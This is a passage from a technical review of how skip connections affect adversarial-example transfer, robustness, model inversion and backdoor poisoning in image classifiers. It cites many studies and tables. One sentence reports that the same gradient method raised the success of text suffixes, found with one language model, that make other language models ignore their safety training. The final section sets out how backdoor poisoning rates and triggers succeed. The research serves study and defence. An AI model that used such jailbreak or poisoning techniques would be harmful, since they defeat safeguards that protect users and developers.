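The change also made attacks on the adversarially trained targets more successful. For one of them, an Inception v3, the success rate of attacks generated on ResNet-152 rose from 12.5% to 31.6%. The source models still misclassified more than 99% of the images.

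Wu and colleagues also report that perturbations transfer better from networks with more skip connections. By their count, DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many as ResNet-152, and perturbations made on it transferred better to every ordinarily trained target in the table. But the two networks differ in many other ways. With ordinary PGD, the number of skip connections made almost no difference among the smaller ResNets. The success rate against Inception v3 was 23.2% from ResNet-18, 24.4% from ResNet-34, 22.8% from ResNet-50 and 23.0% from ResNet-101. Success rates differed between these networks mainly when the attack weakened the branches.

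### Transformers and networks without skip connections

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) extended the method to other architectures in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*. In transformers, they multiplied the gradient through each self-attention and feed-forward branch by γ = 0.6. With the vision transformer ViT-B as the source, this raised PGD's success rate from 16.3% to 21.0% against VGG16 and from 26.0% to 32.6% against TNT-S, another transformer. Both gains are smaller than the gain with a ResNet-50 source and the same γ, which raised success against VGG16 from 45.0% to 58.7%. The method also raised success rates when they used one language model to find text suffixes that make other language models ignore their safety training.

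Wang, Mo and colleagues also extended the method to Inception v3, which has no skip connections. Each of its blocks has four parallel paths with one to three convolutions. They multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolution, so with γ = 0.6 a path with one convolution keeps 60% of its gradient and a path with three keeps about 22%. The attack's success rate rose from 29.7% to 45.4% against VGG16 and from 13.8% to 20.8% against ResNet-152. The method therefore seems to need paths of different lengths, of which a skip connection is the shortest possible.

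### Why the perturbations transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, which is more similar across networks than high-level features are. This would explain why attacks from DenseNets became less effective when γ was too small, since the perturbation would lose the class information that only the branches supply. However, they didn't measure what information each part of the gradient carries, and a poorly chosen γ could weaken attacks for other reasons.

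In their 2024 paper, Wang, Mo and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They mapped the image regions that mattered to a DenseNet-121 and found that these regions spread from small patches to larger areas as γ fell. They conclude that the method makes perturbations more global, but they show this for only four photographs. They also prove that some γ below 1 aligns the attack with the direction that moves an input away from the training data at least as well as γ = 1 does. The theorem covers a single residual block with two inputs and requires conditions on the branch's first and second derivatives that a real network may not meet.

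A method that improves transfer from a network without skip connections makes it harder to credit skip connections for better transfer. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) describes such a method. A ReLU that outputs zero normally blocks the gradient, but in the later layers of the source network, the method lets the gradient through as if the ReLUs weren't there. For attacks made on a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 3% of the pixel range, this raised average success against five other networks from 51.5% to 78.4%. VGG-19 has no skip connections, so the gain can't come from favouring them.

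Guo and colleagues also tested both methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 5% of the pixel range. The average success rate was 38.6% for the basic attack, 52.1% for the Skip Gradient Method, 75.5% for their own method, and 78.9% for the two methods combined. In residual blocks, they rescaled the altered branch gradient to its original size, so their method improved transfer by changing the gradient's direction without weakening it relative to the skip term.

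A larger benchmark confirms that the Skip Gradient Method works but finds more modest gains. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of attacks from the same ResNet-50 on 1,000 images and averaged their success over eight ordinary models, including the source, and five defences. The baseline attack reached 38.3%, the Skip Gradient Method 46.5% and Guo and colleagues' method 46.6%, so Guo and colleagues' method lost its large advantage here. The best attack reached 91.2% by computing gradients on many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. An attacker can therefore get highly transferable perturbations from a ResNet without treating its skip connections specially.

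These results suggest a second explanation, that ordinary attacks overfit to the source network, much as a model can overfit to its training data, and that anything that reduces this overfitting helps them transfer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, provide evidence for this. They multiplied each skip connection in a trained ResNet-50 by a random number between 0.78 and 1.22, which produced a slightly different network, a "ghost", without further training. Random factors in this range reduced classification accuracy by about 10%.

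Using a single ghost as the source cut the attack's average success on other models from 16.3% to 8.4%. Switching to a new ghost at each of the attack's ten steps instead raised it to 23.4%, with almost the same amount of computation as the ordinary attack. The random multipliers average 1, so these ghosts don't systematically favour the skip connections over the branches. The attack improved because the perturbation had to work on several variants of the source. Li and colleagues got a similar, though smaller, improvement from Inception networks without skip connections by randomly switching off some of their internal values. With Inception v4 as the source, success rose from 7.3% to 10.0%.

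The Skip Gradient Method uses no randomness, so Ghost Networks can't establish why it works. It plausibly works by reducing overfitting to the source model. The gradient along a long path is a product of many branch Jacobians, each of which depends on weights specific to that model, and weakening long paths reduces the influence of those weights. More of the remaining gradient may then reflect what the source has in common with other models, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on skip connections. But reduced overfitting also explains the gains from plain and Inception networks, which skip connections alone do not.

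A third proposal concerns interactions between parts of a perturbation. Two parts interact if changing both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) presents a proof that the Skip Gradient Method reduces such interactions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the analysis to a set of methods that includes Ghost Networks, and finds that almost all of them reduce interactions. This proposal is compatible with the overfitting explanation, because a perturbation that relies on a precise combination of changes might well fail on a model that responds a little differently.

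### Good sources and easy targets

Wu and colleagues use the phrase "security weakness of skip connections" for their finding that residual networks are good sources of attacks on other models. The finding does not establish that residual networks are themselves easier to fool. How easily these attacks fool a residual network depends partly on how similar it is to the source. The plain VGG19 was easier to fool than the Inception networks and SENet-154, but perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled DenseNet-201 more often than they fooled VGG19, and those from DenseNet-201 fooled ResNet-152 more often than they fooled VGG19.

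Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 are a closer comparison because their designs are related, but only the second has residual connections. Inception-ResNet v2 was harder to fool in all four columns of the table. Using a source that resembles neither target also limits the effect of similarity. In tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues, ordinary PGD on a ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 more often than it fooled VGG16 (54.5% against 45.0%). With the transformer ViT-B as the source, it fooled VGG16 more often (16.3% against 8.0%).

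In the 2026 benchmark, the baseline attack from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time. It fooled the transformers Swin, PiT and ViT, which all have skip connections, 28.1%, 22.5% and 14.5% of the time. Similarity between convolutional networks may not fully explain this gap, because when Wang, Ge and colleagues used a ViT as the source, their attack, which was designed for transformers, still fooled VGG-16 more often (80.3%) than three other transformers (61.3% to 75.1%).

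These results don't prove that skip connections protect a target. VGG networks are also shallower, older and less accurate than most of the others. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including labels that were wrong before the attack, which inflates attack success rates for less accurate models. Perturbations made for another network are also easier to resist than those made with full knowledge of the target's weights.

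The experiments also do not show that residual networks are better sources than plain ones, since Wu and colleagues used no plain source. They provide little evidence about retention either, because the method changes the gradient on its way back through the source, while the resulting perturbation travels forwards through a different network. One such network, VGG19, has no skip connections to preserve it.

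Wu and colleagues also attacked the source models directly with FGSM, the one-step attack. Weakening the branch gradient raised success from 71.5% to 76.9% on ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% on DenseNet-201, so skip connections can make an effective perturbation easier to find even in the source models. But one-step attacks succeeded less often on deeper ResNets and DenseNets, although these have more skip connections, probably because, according to the paper, a single gradient is a less reliable guide in more complex networks. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, fooled both networks almost every time without weakening the branch gradient.

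### Retraining without skip connections

A more direct test is to remove the skip connections, retrain the network and attack it again. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* does this for an attack with a different goal, reconstructing private training data. The attacker has the weights of a face-recognition model and a second model that generates realistic faces. They use gradients to adjust the generator's input until the recognition model assigns a high probability that the generated face belongs to a chosen person. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate evaluation model classifies as that person.

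The researchers removed the skip connections from one of a network's four stages at a time and trained each version the same way. They left out the third stage because removing its connections severely reduced accuracy. The results for two ResNets, in per cent, were as follows.

| Skip connections removed from | ResNet-50 attack accuracy | ResNet-101 attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No stage | 82.8 | 83.0 |
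| First stage | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Second stage | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Last stage | 68.4 | 58.7 |

Removing the last stage's connections also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 94.6% to 92.9% for ResNet-50 and from 94.9% to 92.4% for ResNet-101. More accurate models tend to leak more, so this drop could itself reduce leakage. But when the researchers compared versions with similar ordinary accuracy, attack accuracy was still about 10 to 15 points lower for most of the ResNets they tested and 30 to 35 points lower for DenseNets.

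Two of the paper's results cast doubt on its explanation that skip connections help the gradient flow back during the attack. After skip connections were removed from ResNet-101, the attack still found faces that the model assigned to the chosen person with a probability close to 1, so the gradient was good enough to produce the intended classification. However, the faces resembled the real person less often.

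The other result comes from RepVGG, a design that trains with skip connections and then merges each block into a single convolution that computes the same function. The merged network has no skip connections, but its gradients with respect to the image are unchanged. Attack accuracy on one version was 80.7% before merging and 80.6% after. Skip connections therefore matter because they affect the function the network learns during training, and they need not be present during the attack.

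Even a short period of training with skip connections may be enough. The researchers trained ResNet-101 with all of its skip connections for 5 epochs (passes through the training data), then without those in the last stage for the remaining 95. Attack accuracy rose to 77.3%, reversing most of the drop from 83.0% to 58.7%. Ordinary accuracy also recovered, to 94.2%, which probably explains some of the increase in attack accuracy.

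## Robustness of architectures trained and attacked under the same conditions

Plain networks usually do worse than residual networks when researchers train both in the same way and attack both directly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if skip connections made networks easier to attack, but very few of these studies change only the skip connections. Most studies that compare architectures this way use adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and allow the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8/255. The results in this section use that setup unless stated otherwise.

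### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of architectures requires an equally strong attack on every network. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a plain VGG-11 adversarially. Its robust accuracy was 56.7% under the one-step FGSM, 45.5% under 20-step PGD and 39.8% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth, Square, needs only the network's outputs, so gradient masking is less likely to inflate the score.

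Robustness also depends on the training method. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists published results for WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. Four methods of adversarial training, all using the same 500,000 extra images, gave robust accuracies between 59.5% and 62.8% under AutoAttack. The choice of when to stop training matters about as much. One network that Huang, Wang and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 49.2% at its best checkpoint and 46.1% at the end of training.

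Researchers can match the size of two networks by parameters (weights) or by computation, but networks matched on one can differ on the other. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared their redesigned network, WRN-34-R, with a standard one that has almost the same number of parameters (66 million against 68 million). But according to Huang, Lu and colleagues, the redesigned network needs twice as much computation.

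Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an image that the network already misclassifies counts as an error without any attack. Robust accuracy also varies by chance. The standard WideResNet-34-10 scored 51.4% in one of the 2021 study's experiments and 52.0% in another under the same attack. A half-point difference between two architectures therefore means little unless it is averaged over several runs.

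### With and without skip connections

Skip connections that only add signals have no weights, so removing them leaves the number of parameters unchanged. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020) compared small residual networks with plain versions that lacked these connections, training both normally on CIFAR-10 and attacking them with FGSM. The residual versions were consistently more robust among the narrowest networks, but at twice that width the plain version was more robust at two of the depths tested.

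Cazenavette and his co-authors attribute these exceptions to the residual networks reaching zero training loss so quickly that they stopped changing before the phase in which robustness usually improved. This explanation fits poorly with another of their results, in which an ordinary feed-forward network became less robust as training continued. A larger problem is that the deeper plain networks struggled to train, and a network that has learned its task badly may be easy to fool for that reason alone.

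Huang, Lu and colleagues came closer to an equal test. They removed the skip connections from WideResNets of several sizes and trained the networks adversarially. They show the results only as a curve, next to the curves for three types of residual block, on a scale from 50% to 55%, so removing the skip connections probably changed robust accuracy by no more than about five points at these sizes. These plain networks were wide and used batch normalization, unlike the deep, narrow ones that Kumano and colleagues could not train adversarially. Neither study shows that networks with and without skip connections trained equally well, so the effect of skip connections alone remains uncertain.

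Comparisons between whole families of networks are less controlled. The table shows three networks from the 2021 study, all with the same adversarial training. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack.

| Network | Skip connections | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
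|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | none | 9.2 | 77.8% | 39.8% | 51% |
| DenseNet-121 | joined | 7.0 | 86.1% | 50.3% | 58% |
| WideResNet-34-12 | added | 66.5 | 87.2% | 49.2% | 56% |

The plain network is the least robust, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. It is also by far the shallowest, which could explain the difference just as well.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found the same ranking in networks that label every pixel of an image. Networks with residual connections were more robust than those based on VGG, even when the VGG network had orders of magnitude more parameters. The paper leaves the effect of residual connections as an open question.

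The ranking can reverse under ordinary training. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) tests three ordinarily trained networks with clean accuracies between 91% and 93%. Under AutoAttack with a limit of only 1/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was 43.8% for the plain VGG-16, 42.2% for EfficientNet-B0 and 12.4% for ResNet-20. EfficientNet-B0 also has skip connections but scored almost as well as VGG-16, so skip connections can't be the main reason for ResNet-20's low score. Suresh et al. attribute VGG-16's result to its max-pooling and larger number of filters.

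### Random pixel changes

The strongest result in favour of plain networks comes from a study without an attacker. In *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, Cheng and Hu (2020) trained several networks on handwritten digits until nearly all reached 99% accuracy. They then changed up to 200 of each image's 784 pixels, chosen at random within a category such as white pixels or pixels on the edge of the digit. The table shows accuracy after 200 changes.

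| Network | White to black | Black to white | Any pixel inverted | Edge pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.8% | 62.1% | 36.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 51.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 48.9% | 55.9% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 53.1% | 13.3% | 17.7% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 40.6% | 39.6% | 31.0% | 60.9% |

Cheng and Hu conclude that networks without residual connections appear to be more robust. VGG-19, which has none, performs best, but the fully connected network also has none and performs worst when white pixels turn black. Deeper ResNets, which have more residual connections, also generally resisted these changes better than shallower ones.

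These changes aren't adversarial in the sense used here, because nobody searches for the pixels that would do the most damage. DeepFool does search for them. It typically alters at least 200 pixels, and it cut the accuracy of a similar convolutional network to 13.0%. Rothauge and colleagues found that random and adversarial perturbations can grow very differently inside the same ResNet. VGG-19's lead in this test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

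### Dense connections

A search over many architectures can test whether additional connections help. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) built a large network from repeated cells. Each cell has 14 possible links between its nodes, and each link can carry a convolution, an unchanged copy of the signal, both or neither. They trained the large network adversarially, switching off random links at each step so that its weights would work for many subsets of links. Then they sampled 1,000 of these subsets, trained each for three more epochs and attacked it with PGD.

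Robust accuracy averaged 50.3% and rose with density, the share of possible operations that a network uses. A linear classifier given only each network's list of operations separated the 300 most robust networks from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy on its training data. Almost all of its weights were positive, so nearly every additional operation made it more likely to classify a network as robust.

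A denser network usually has more convolutions and therefore more parameters, so density does not measure connectivity alone. Guo and colleagues found that robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions. A convolution between neighbouring nodes helped more than one that skipped over a node. In networks with at most ten convolutions, robustness was higher when a larger share of them linked neighbouring nodes, so a limited number of convolutions was better placed there than on connections that skipped nodes.

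They used these findings to design a family of networks called RobNets and reported a gain of about five points over widely used architectures. Huang, Lu and colleagues later compared one of them with a WideResNet under conditions that were unusually well matched:

| | RobNet-large-v2 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Computation (billion operations per image) | 5.1 | 5.2 |
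| Clean accuracy | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 52.8% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 47.5% | 51.7% |

Here the more densely connected network is about four points less robust under AutoAttack. In the 2021 study, DenseNet-121 did slightly better than a WideResNet almost ten times its size, so dense connections aren't necessarily harmful. But the correlation across sampled networks isn't good evidence that adding connections to a finished design will make it more robust.

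### Depth and width

WideResNets have three stages, each with half the image resolution of the one before. The standard WideResNet-34-10 has five residual blocks per stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations adversarially. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points in robust accuracy, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million.

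The best combination had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.0%, compared with 51.4% for the standard network, which has twice as many parameters and ranked 45th. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the best of 125 results on the same test images is likely to overstate that network's true accuracy. However, the top five networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

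Width had a similar effect. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its standard width raised robust accuracy from 52.0% to 54.3%, although the network lost almost two-thirds of its parameters. Narrowing either of the first two stages by the same proportion reduced robustness.

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths, as part of a study of more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. The best networks again had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two. The rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for total depth and 0.22 for total width. In a random pair of these networks, the deeper one is more robust roughly 78% of the time and the wider one roughly 61%. Huang, Lu and colleagues call these correlations insubstantial, but the one for depth is fairly strong.

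They also divided a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. Robustness peaked when blocks made up 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, and fell quickly above that. The best networks were therefore deeper and narrower than standard WideResNets. If skip connections made networks more vulnerable by preserving perturbations, we would not expect adding residual blocks to the early stages to make a network more robust.

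### Why a large last stage can hurt

Huang, Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason based on worst-case growth. For a fully connected layer with h₁ inputs, h₂ outputs and random weights of standard deviation σ, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

(√h₁ + √h₂) × σ

Multiplying this over the layers gives an upper limit that increases with both width and depth. But designers usually start wider layers with smaller weights, and if σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, the limit for a layer doesn't depend on its width. The formula is also the same for every layer, so it can't explain why extra capacity helps in the first two stages and hurts only in the last.

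Their measurements are more informative. For each image, they used PGD to find a perturbation, then divided the total change in a layer's outputs by the largest change to any pixel. Narrowing the first stage reduced this ratio within that stage but not at the class scores. Narrowing the second stage reduced it both within that stage and at the class scores, but didn't make the network more robust. Narrowing the last stage reduced it at the class scores and made the network more robust.

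WRN-34-R, which has two wide early stages and a narrow last stage, was more robust than a standard network of similar size. Perturbations caused larger total changes in its first two stages than in those of the standard network, but smaller changes in its class scores. The larger early changes are partly an artefact, because a wider layer has more outputs to add up, but the result still shows that a large disturbance in the middle of a network doesn't have to reach the output.

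The researchers suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, while the early stages need enough capacity to learn from perturbed images. A smaller last stage might also help by reducing overfitting, but the evidence for this is weak. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by about as much in WRN-34-R (3.3 points) as in the standard network (3.1 points).

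Applying the same rule to other families also helped, though less. Under AutoAttack, shrinking the last part of VGG-11 raised robust accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%, and the corresponding change to DenseNet-121 raised it from 50.3% to 50.5%. WRN-34-R scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than the standard network on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. Because the rule also helped VGG-11, which has no skip connections, its benefit doesn't seem to depend on them.

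### The design of the block

Two of the changes that Huang, Lu and colleagues made to residual blocks directly affect skip connections. The first was to move the ReLU from after the addition to before each convolution, an order that He and colleagues introduced in 2016. The skip connection then copies its input exactly. This order substantially improved robustness under adversarial training in the basic block used in WideResNets. The exact copying may not be the reason, because the new order also changes the residual branch.

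The second change was to add squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that multiplies each channel by a factor it computes from the whole image. Adding the module to the branch in the usual way lowered robust accuracy from 55.1% to 54.5% under an attack devised by Carlini and Wagner. When the researchers also added a skip connection around the module, robust accuracy rose to 56.0%. They suspect that the module alone suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. The skip connection lets the original signal bypass the module.

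They then combined several improvements in their largest network, which raised robust accuracy under the same attack from 54.5% with the basic block to 57.8% with the final design. The largest single gain, 1.4 points, came from splitting a convolution into groups that pass their results from one to the next. This lets the signal take routes of different lengths through the block, and in these experiments more routes made the network more robust.

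Some of the findings don't carry over to other setups. In a study of design principles for robust convolutional networks, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation improves robustness if the module isn't too narrow. The setting that had lowered the result by 0.6 points in the other study raised theirs by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. They combined the module with a smooth alternative to ReLU, a first stage that keeps the image at full resolution for longer, and a new balance of depth and width. Their version of ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, so it also has a very small last stage.

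The benefit of the redesign depended heavily on the training method. For a WideResNet-28-10 with standard adversarial training, the redesign raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 52.0%. With TRADES, a method that trains on clean and perturbed images together, it raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 52.1%. Switching the original architecture from standard adversarial training to TRADES improved its robust accuracy almost as much as redesigning it under standard training did.

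### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. Comparing them with ResNets shows how strongly the training recipe affects robustness rankings, but it can't show whether skip connections matter, because both architectures have them. Peng and colleagues trained many networks on ImageNet with the same fast method of adversarial training and attacked them with PGD, limited to 4/255 per pixel. Under this attack, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 30.4%, and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, had an accuracy of 18.5%.

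ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers, did even worse, with 10.5% accuracy under attack and only 21.4% on clean images. With a recipe suited to it, the same architecture reached 67.6% on clean images and 41.6% under AutoAttack. The common recipe was fair only in that every network used it. Its settings suit ResNets, while transformers usually need a different optimizer, much smaller learning rates and stronger data augmentation.

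With recipes tuned to each design, the gap largely disappears. The table shows ImageNet results that Peng and colleagues collected or measured themselves.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | transformer | 22 | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-50 with a smooth activation | convolutional | 26 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | transformer | 26 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
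| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 29 | 67.6% | 41.6% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | convolutional | 26 | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| XCiT-L12 | transformer | 104 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | convolutional | 104 | 73.4% | 48.9% |

The first two rows are the most useful because both results come from one earlier study by Bai and colleagues. The two networks in those rows are equally robust. The redesigned convolutional networks are the most robust at both sizes, but by less than 3 points, and their designers chose the architecture for robustness under their own training method.

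Similar comparisons on CIFAR-10 are less fair. In Peng and colleagues' collection, the best transformer reaches 57.6%. A redesigned WideResNet reaches 65.7%, but it trained on a million additional generated images, and without them it reaches 51.8%.

### Leaderboards, data and compute

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under standardized attacks. Its entries differ in training data, training method and size, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison of architectures. Huang, Lu and colleagues also point out that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard's extra-data column counts only external images. Images that developers generated with another model are mentioned only in the method description.

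Little of the improvement in the best results came from architecture. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that, among methods that used no extra data, the record accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.0% in 2018 to 60.1%, mainly through better training methods, data augmentation and larger WideResNets. Their own architecture raised it to 61.1%, with a little over half as many parameters as the previous best network.

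Results from Peng and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the effects of training data and architecture. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, and for a redesigned version of the same size. The models in the last two rows were trained with a newer method as well as the generated images.

| Training | Standard architecture | Redesigned architecture | Gain from redesign |
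|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images only | 50.2% | 52.1% | 1.9 points |
| 1 million generated images | 65.0% | 66.3% | 1.3 points |
| 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.4 points |

Better training and more data add about 20 points, while the redesign adds less than 2. The redesign also matters less as the amount of data grows, at least in this very large network.

In smaller networks, a better architecture can replace a lot of computation. With a million generated images, a redesigned network with 37 million parameters reached 65.1%, about the same as the standard network with 267 million. All of these networks are residual, so the leading results in these studies show that networks with skip connections can be among the most robust available, but they don't show that skip connections are necessary for robustness.

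### A first layer that filters noise

Some designers try to build networks that dilute perturbations. Suresh and colleagues replaced only the first layer of several networks. In ResNet-20, they enlarged this layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels, increased their number from 16 to 256 and added max-pooling over 5 × 5 patches. Large filters can average out small changes between neighbouring pixels, and max-pooling discards most of the values in each patch.

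With ordinary training and a limit of 1/255 per pixel, the filter raised ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%, so the filter removed useful information too. A similar change to the plain VGG-16 raised robust accuracy from 43.8% to 60.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4%. The 1/255 limit is an eighth of the standard limit, so these results aren't comparable with those of adversarially trained networks attacked at the standard one.

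The researchers measured the perturbation after ResNet-20's first residual block to test whether the layer removes noise. It was about four times smaller with the new layer. But they divided it by the peak value of the input image, so this isn't the relative perturbation, and a layer that shrank all its outputs would also score better. Across eight variants of the layer, those with less noise mostly had higher accuracy under PGD, which gives the explanation some support.

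The tests included no adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. With the new layer, ResNet-20 scored slightly higher under 40-step PGD (60.0%) than under one-step FGSM (59.6%), and VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 also scored higher under PGD. An attack with more steps should normally do more damage, so the gradients in these networks may be a poor guide for attacks. However, AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, and most of the improvement survived it.

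### Amplifying and damping channels

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module called A3 near the end of an adversarially trained network. For each image, the module computes a number s between 0 and 1 for every channel, then multiplies the channel by 1 − s to damp it or by 1 + s to amplify it. During training, the network learns to classify perturbed images well using the damped version and to move away from the amplified version, which serves as a bad example. After training, the network uses only the damped version to make predictions.

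The module adds 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million. With it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD rose from 47.5% to 57.0%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 44.3% to 47.3%. In a WideResNet-34-10, the gains were 6.9 points under PGD and 3.4 points under AutoAttack.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that damping has little to do with the more reliable gain. The researchers trained ResNet-18 with the module and then switched the module off:

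| ResNet-18 | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Trained with the module, then switched off | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Trained with the module, switched on | 57.0% | 47.3% |

With the module off, the network keeps 2.4 of the 3 points gained under AutoAttack, so most of that gain comes from the different training. It loses about 8 of the 9.5 points gained under PGD. The damping itself therefore seems mainly to make PGD less effective, without making the network much harder to fool.

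Gonçalves and colleagues ran three standard checks for gradient masking. Attacks became more successful with more steps and with larger perturbations, and attacks that used gradients did better than the one that didn't. These checks rule out the crudest kinds of masking, but they didn't include an attack tailored to the module. One simple such attack would be to compute the perturbation with the module switched off and apply it with the module on.

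A defence that improves accuracy under one attack may not improve it under another. The same study tested two older modules, CAS and CIFS, which suppress the channels they identify as vulnerable. Both raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD, by 1.4 and 1.9 points, but lowered it under AutoAttack, by 0.9 and 0.6 points.

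## Poisoning success compared across architectures

A backdoor attack works only if the network learns to link the trigger to the target class. The trigger must pass through the layers clearly enough for the network to learn this link during training, and it must pass through them again at test time. An attack can fail because the layers weaken the trigger or because training never forms the link. The claim about skip connections concerns the first cause, but the attack success rate alone doesn't show which cause is responsible for a failure.

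Training adjusts the weights using the average gradient over the training images. If a share p of them contains the trigger, this average is

(1 − p) g_clean + p g_poison

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the two groups. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, g_clean gets 249 times the weight of g_poison. A backdoor can still take hold, because clean images of different classes pull the weights in different directions while the poisoned images all pull towards one class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, measured this in an 18-layer ResNet. The poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones, and their gradients agreed more closely with one another. In most cases the network also learned the poisoned images faster.

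### Where VGG resists poisoning

Hammoud and Ghanem based their dilution explanation on backdoors with very faint triggers, which they tuned separately to each network. The table shows their attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at four poisoning rates.

| Network | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.5 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.8 | 66.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
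| ResNet-50 | 53.6 | 87.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.0 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 98.7 |
| WideResNet-34 | 84.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| VGG19 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 99.4 |

With 200 of 50,000 images poisoned (0.4%), the attack worked on every network with skip connections and almost never on VGG19. The gap was as wide on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate on VGG19 was still 0.4% when 1% of the images were poisoned, while it was above 90% on the other five networks. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the success rate with 0.4% of the images poisoned was 3% on VGG19 and at least 97% on the others.

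With 500 poisoned images instead of 200, the attack on VGG19 succeeded 99.4% of the time, although the trigger was just as faint (last column of the table). This is hard to reconcile with dilution, because more poisoned images wouldn't help if a plain stack of layers inevitably diluted the trigger. VGG19's layers can evidently carry a faint trigger to the output when the network is trained on enough poisoned images, so its resistance at 0.4% must arise at least partly from learning.

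The gap also depends on the trigger. In one variant of the attack, Hammoud and Ghanem chose some of the trigger's values at random. At 0.4% poisoning, this variant had a success rate of 90% on ResNet-18 and 57% on VGG19, which had been almost immune to the original attack.

Each network had its own trigger, but a bad trigger is unlikely to explain VGG19's result. When they used VGG19's trigger to poison ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of only 0.1%, the success rate was 51%, compared with 1.5% for ResNet-18's own trigger. So VGG19's trigger was easy to learn, at least for a ResNet. This is evidence of a real difference between the two networks, though it doesn't show that skip connections are the reason.

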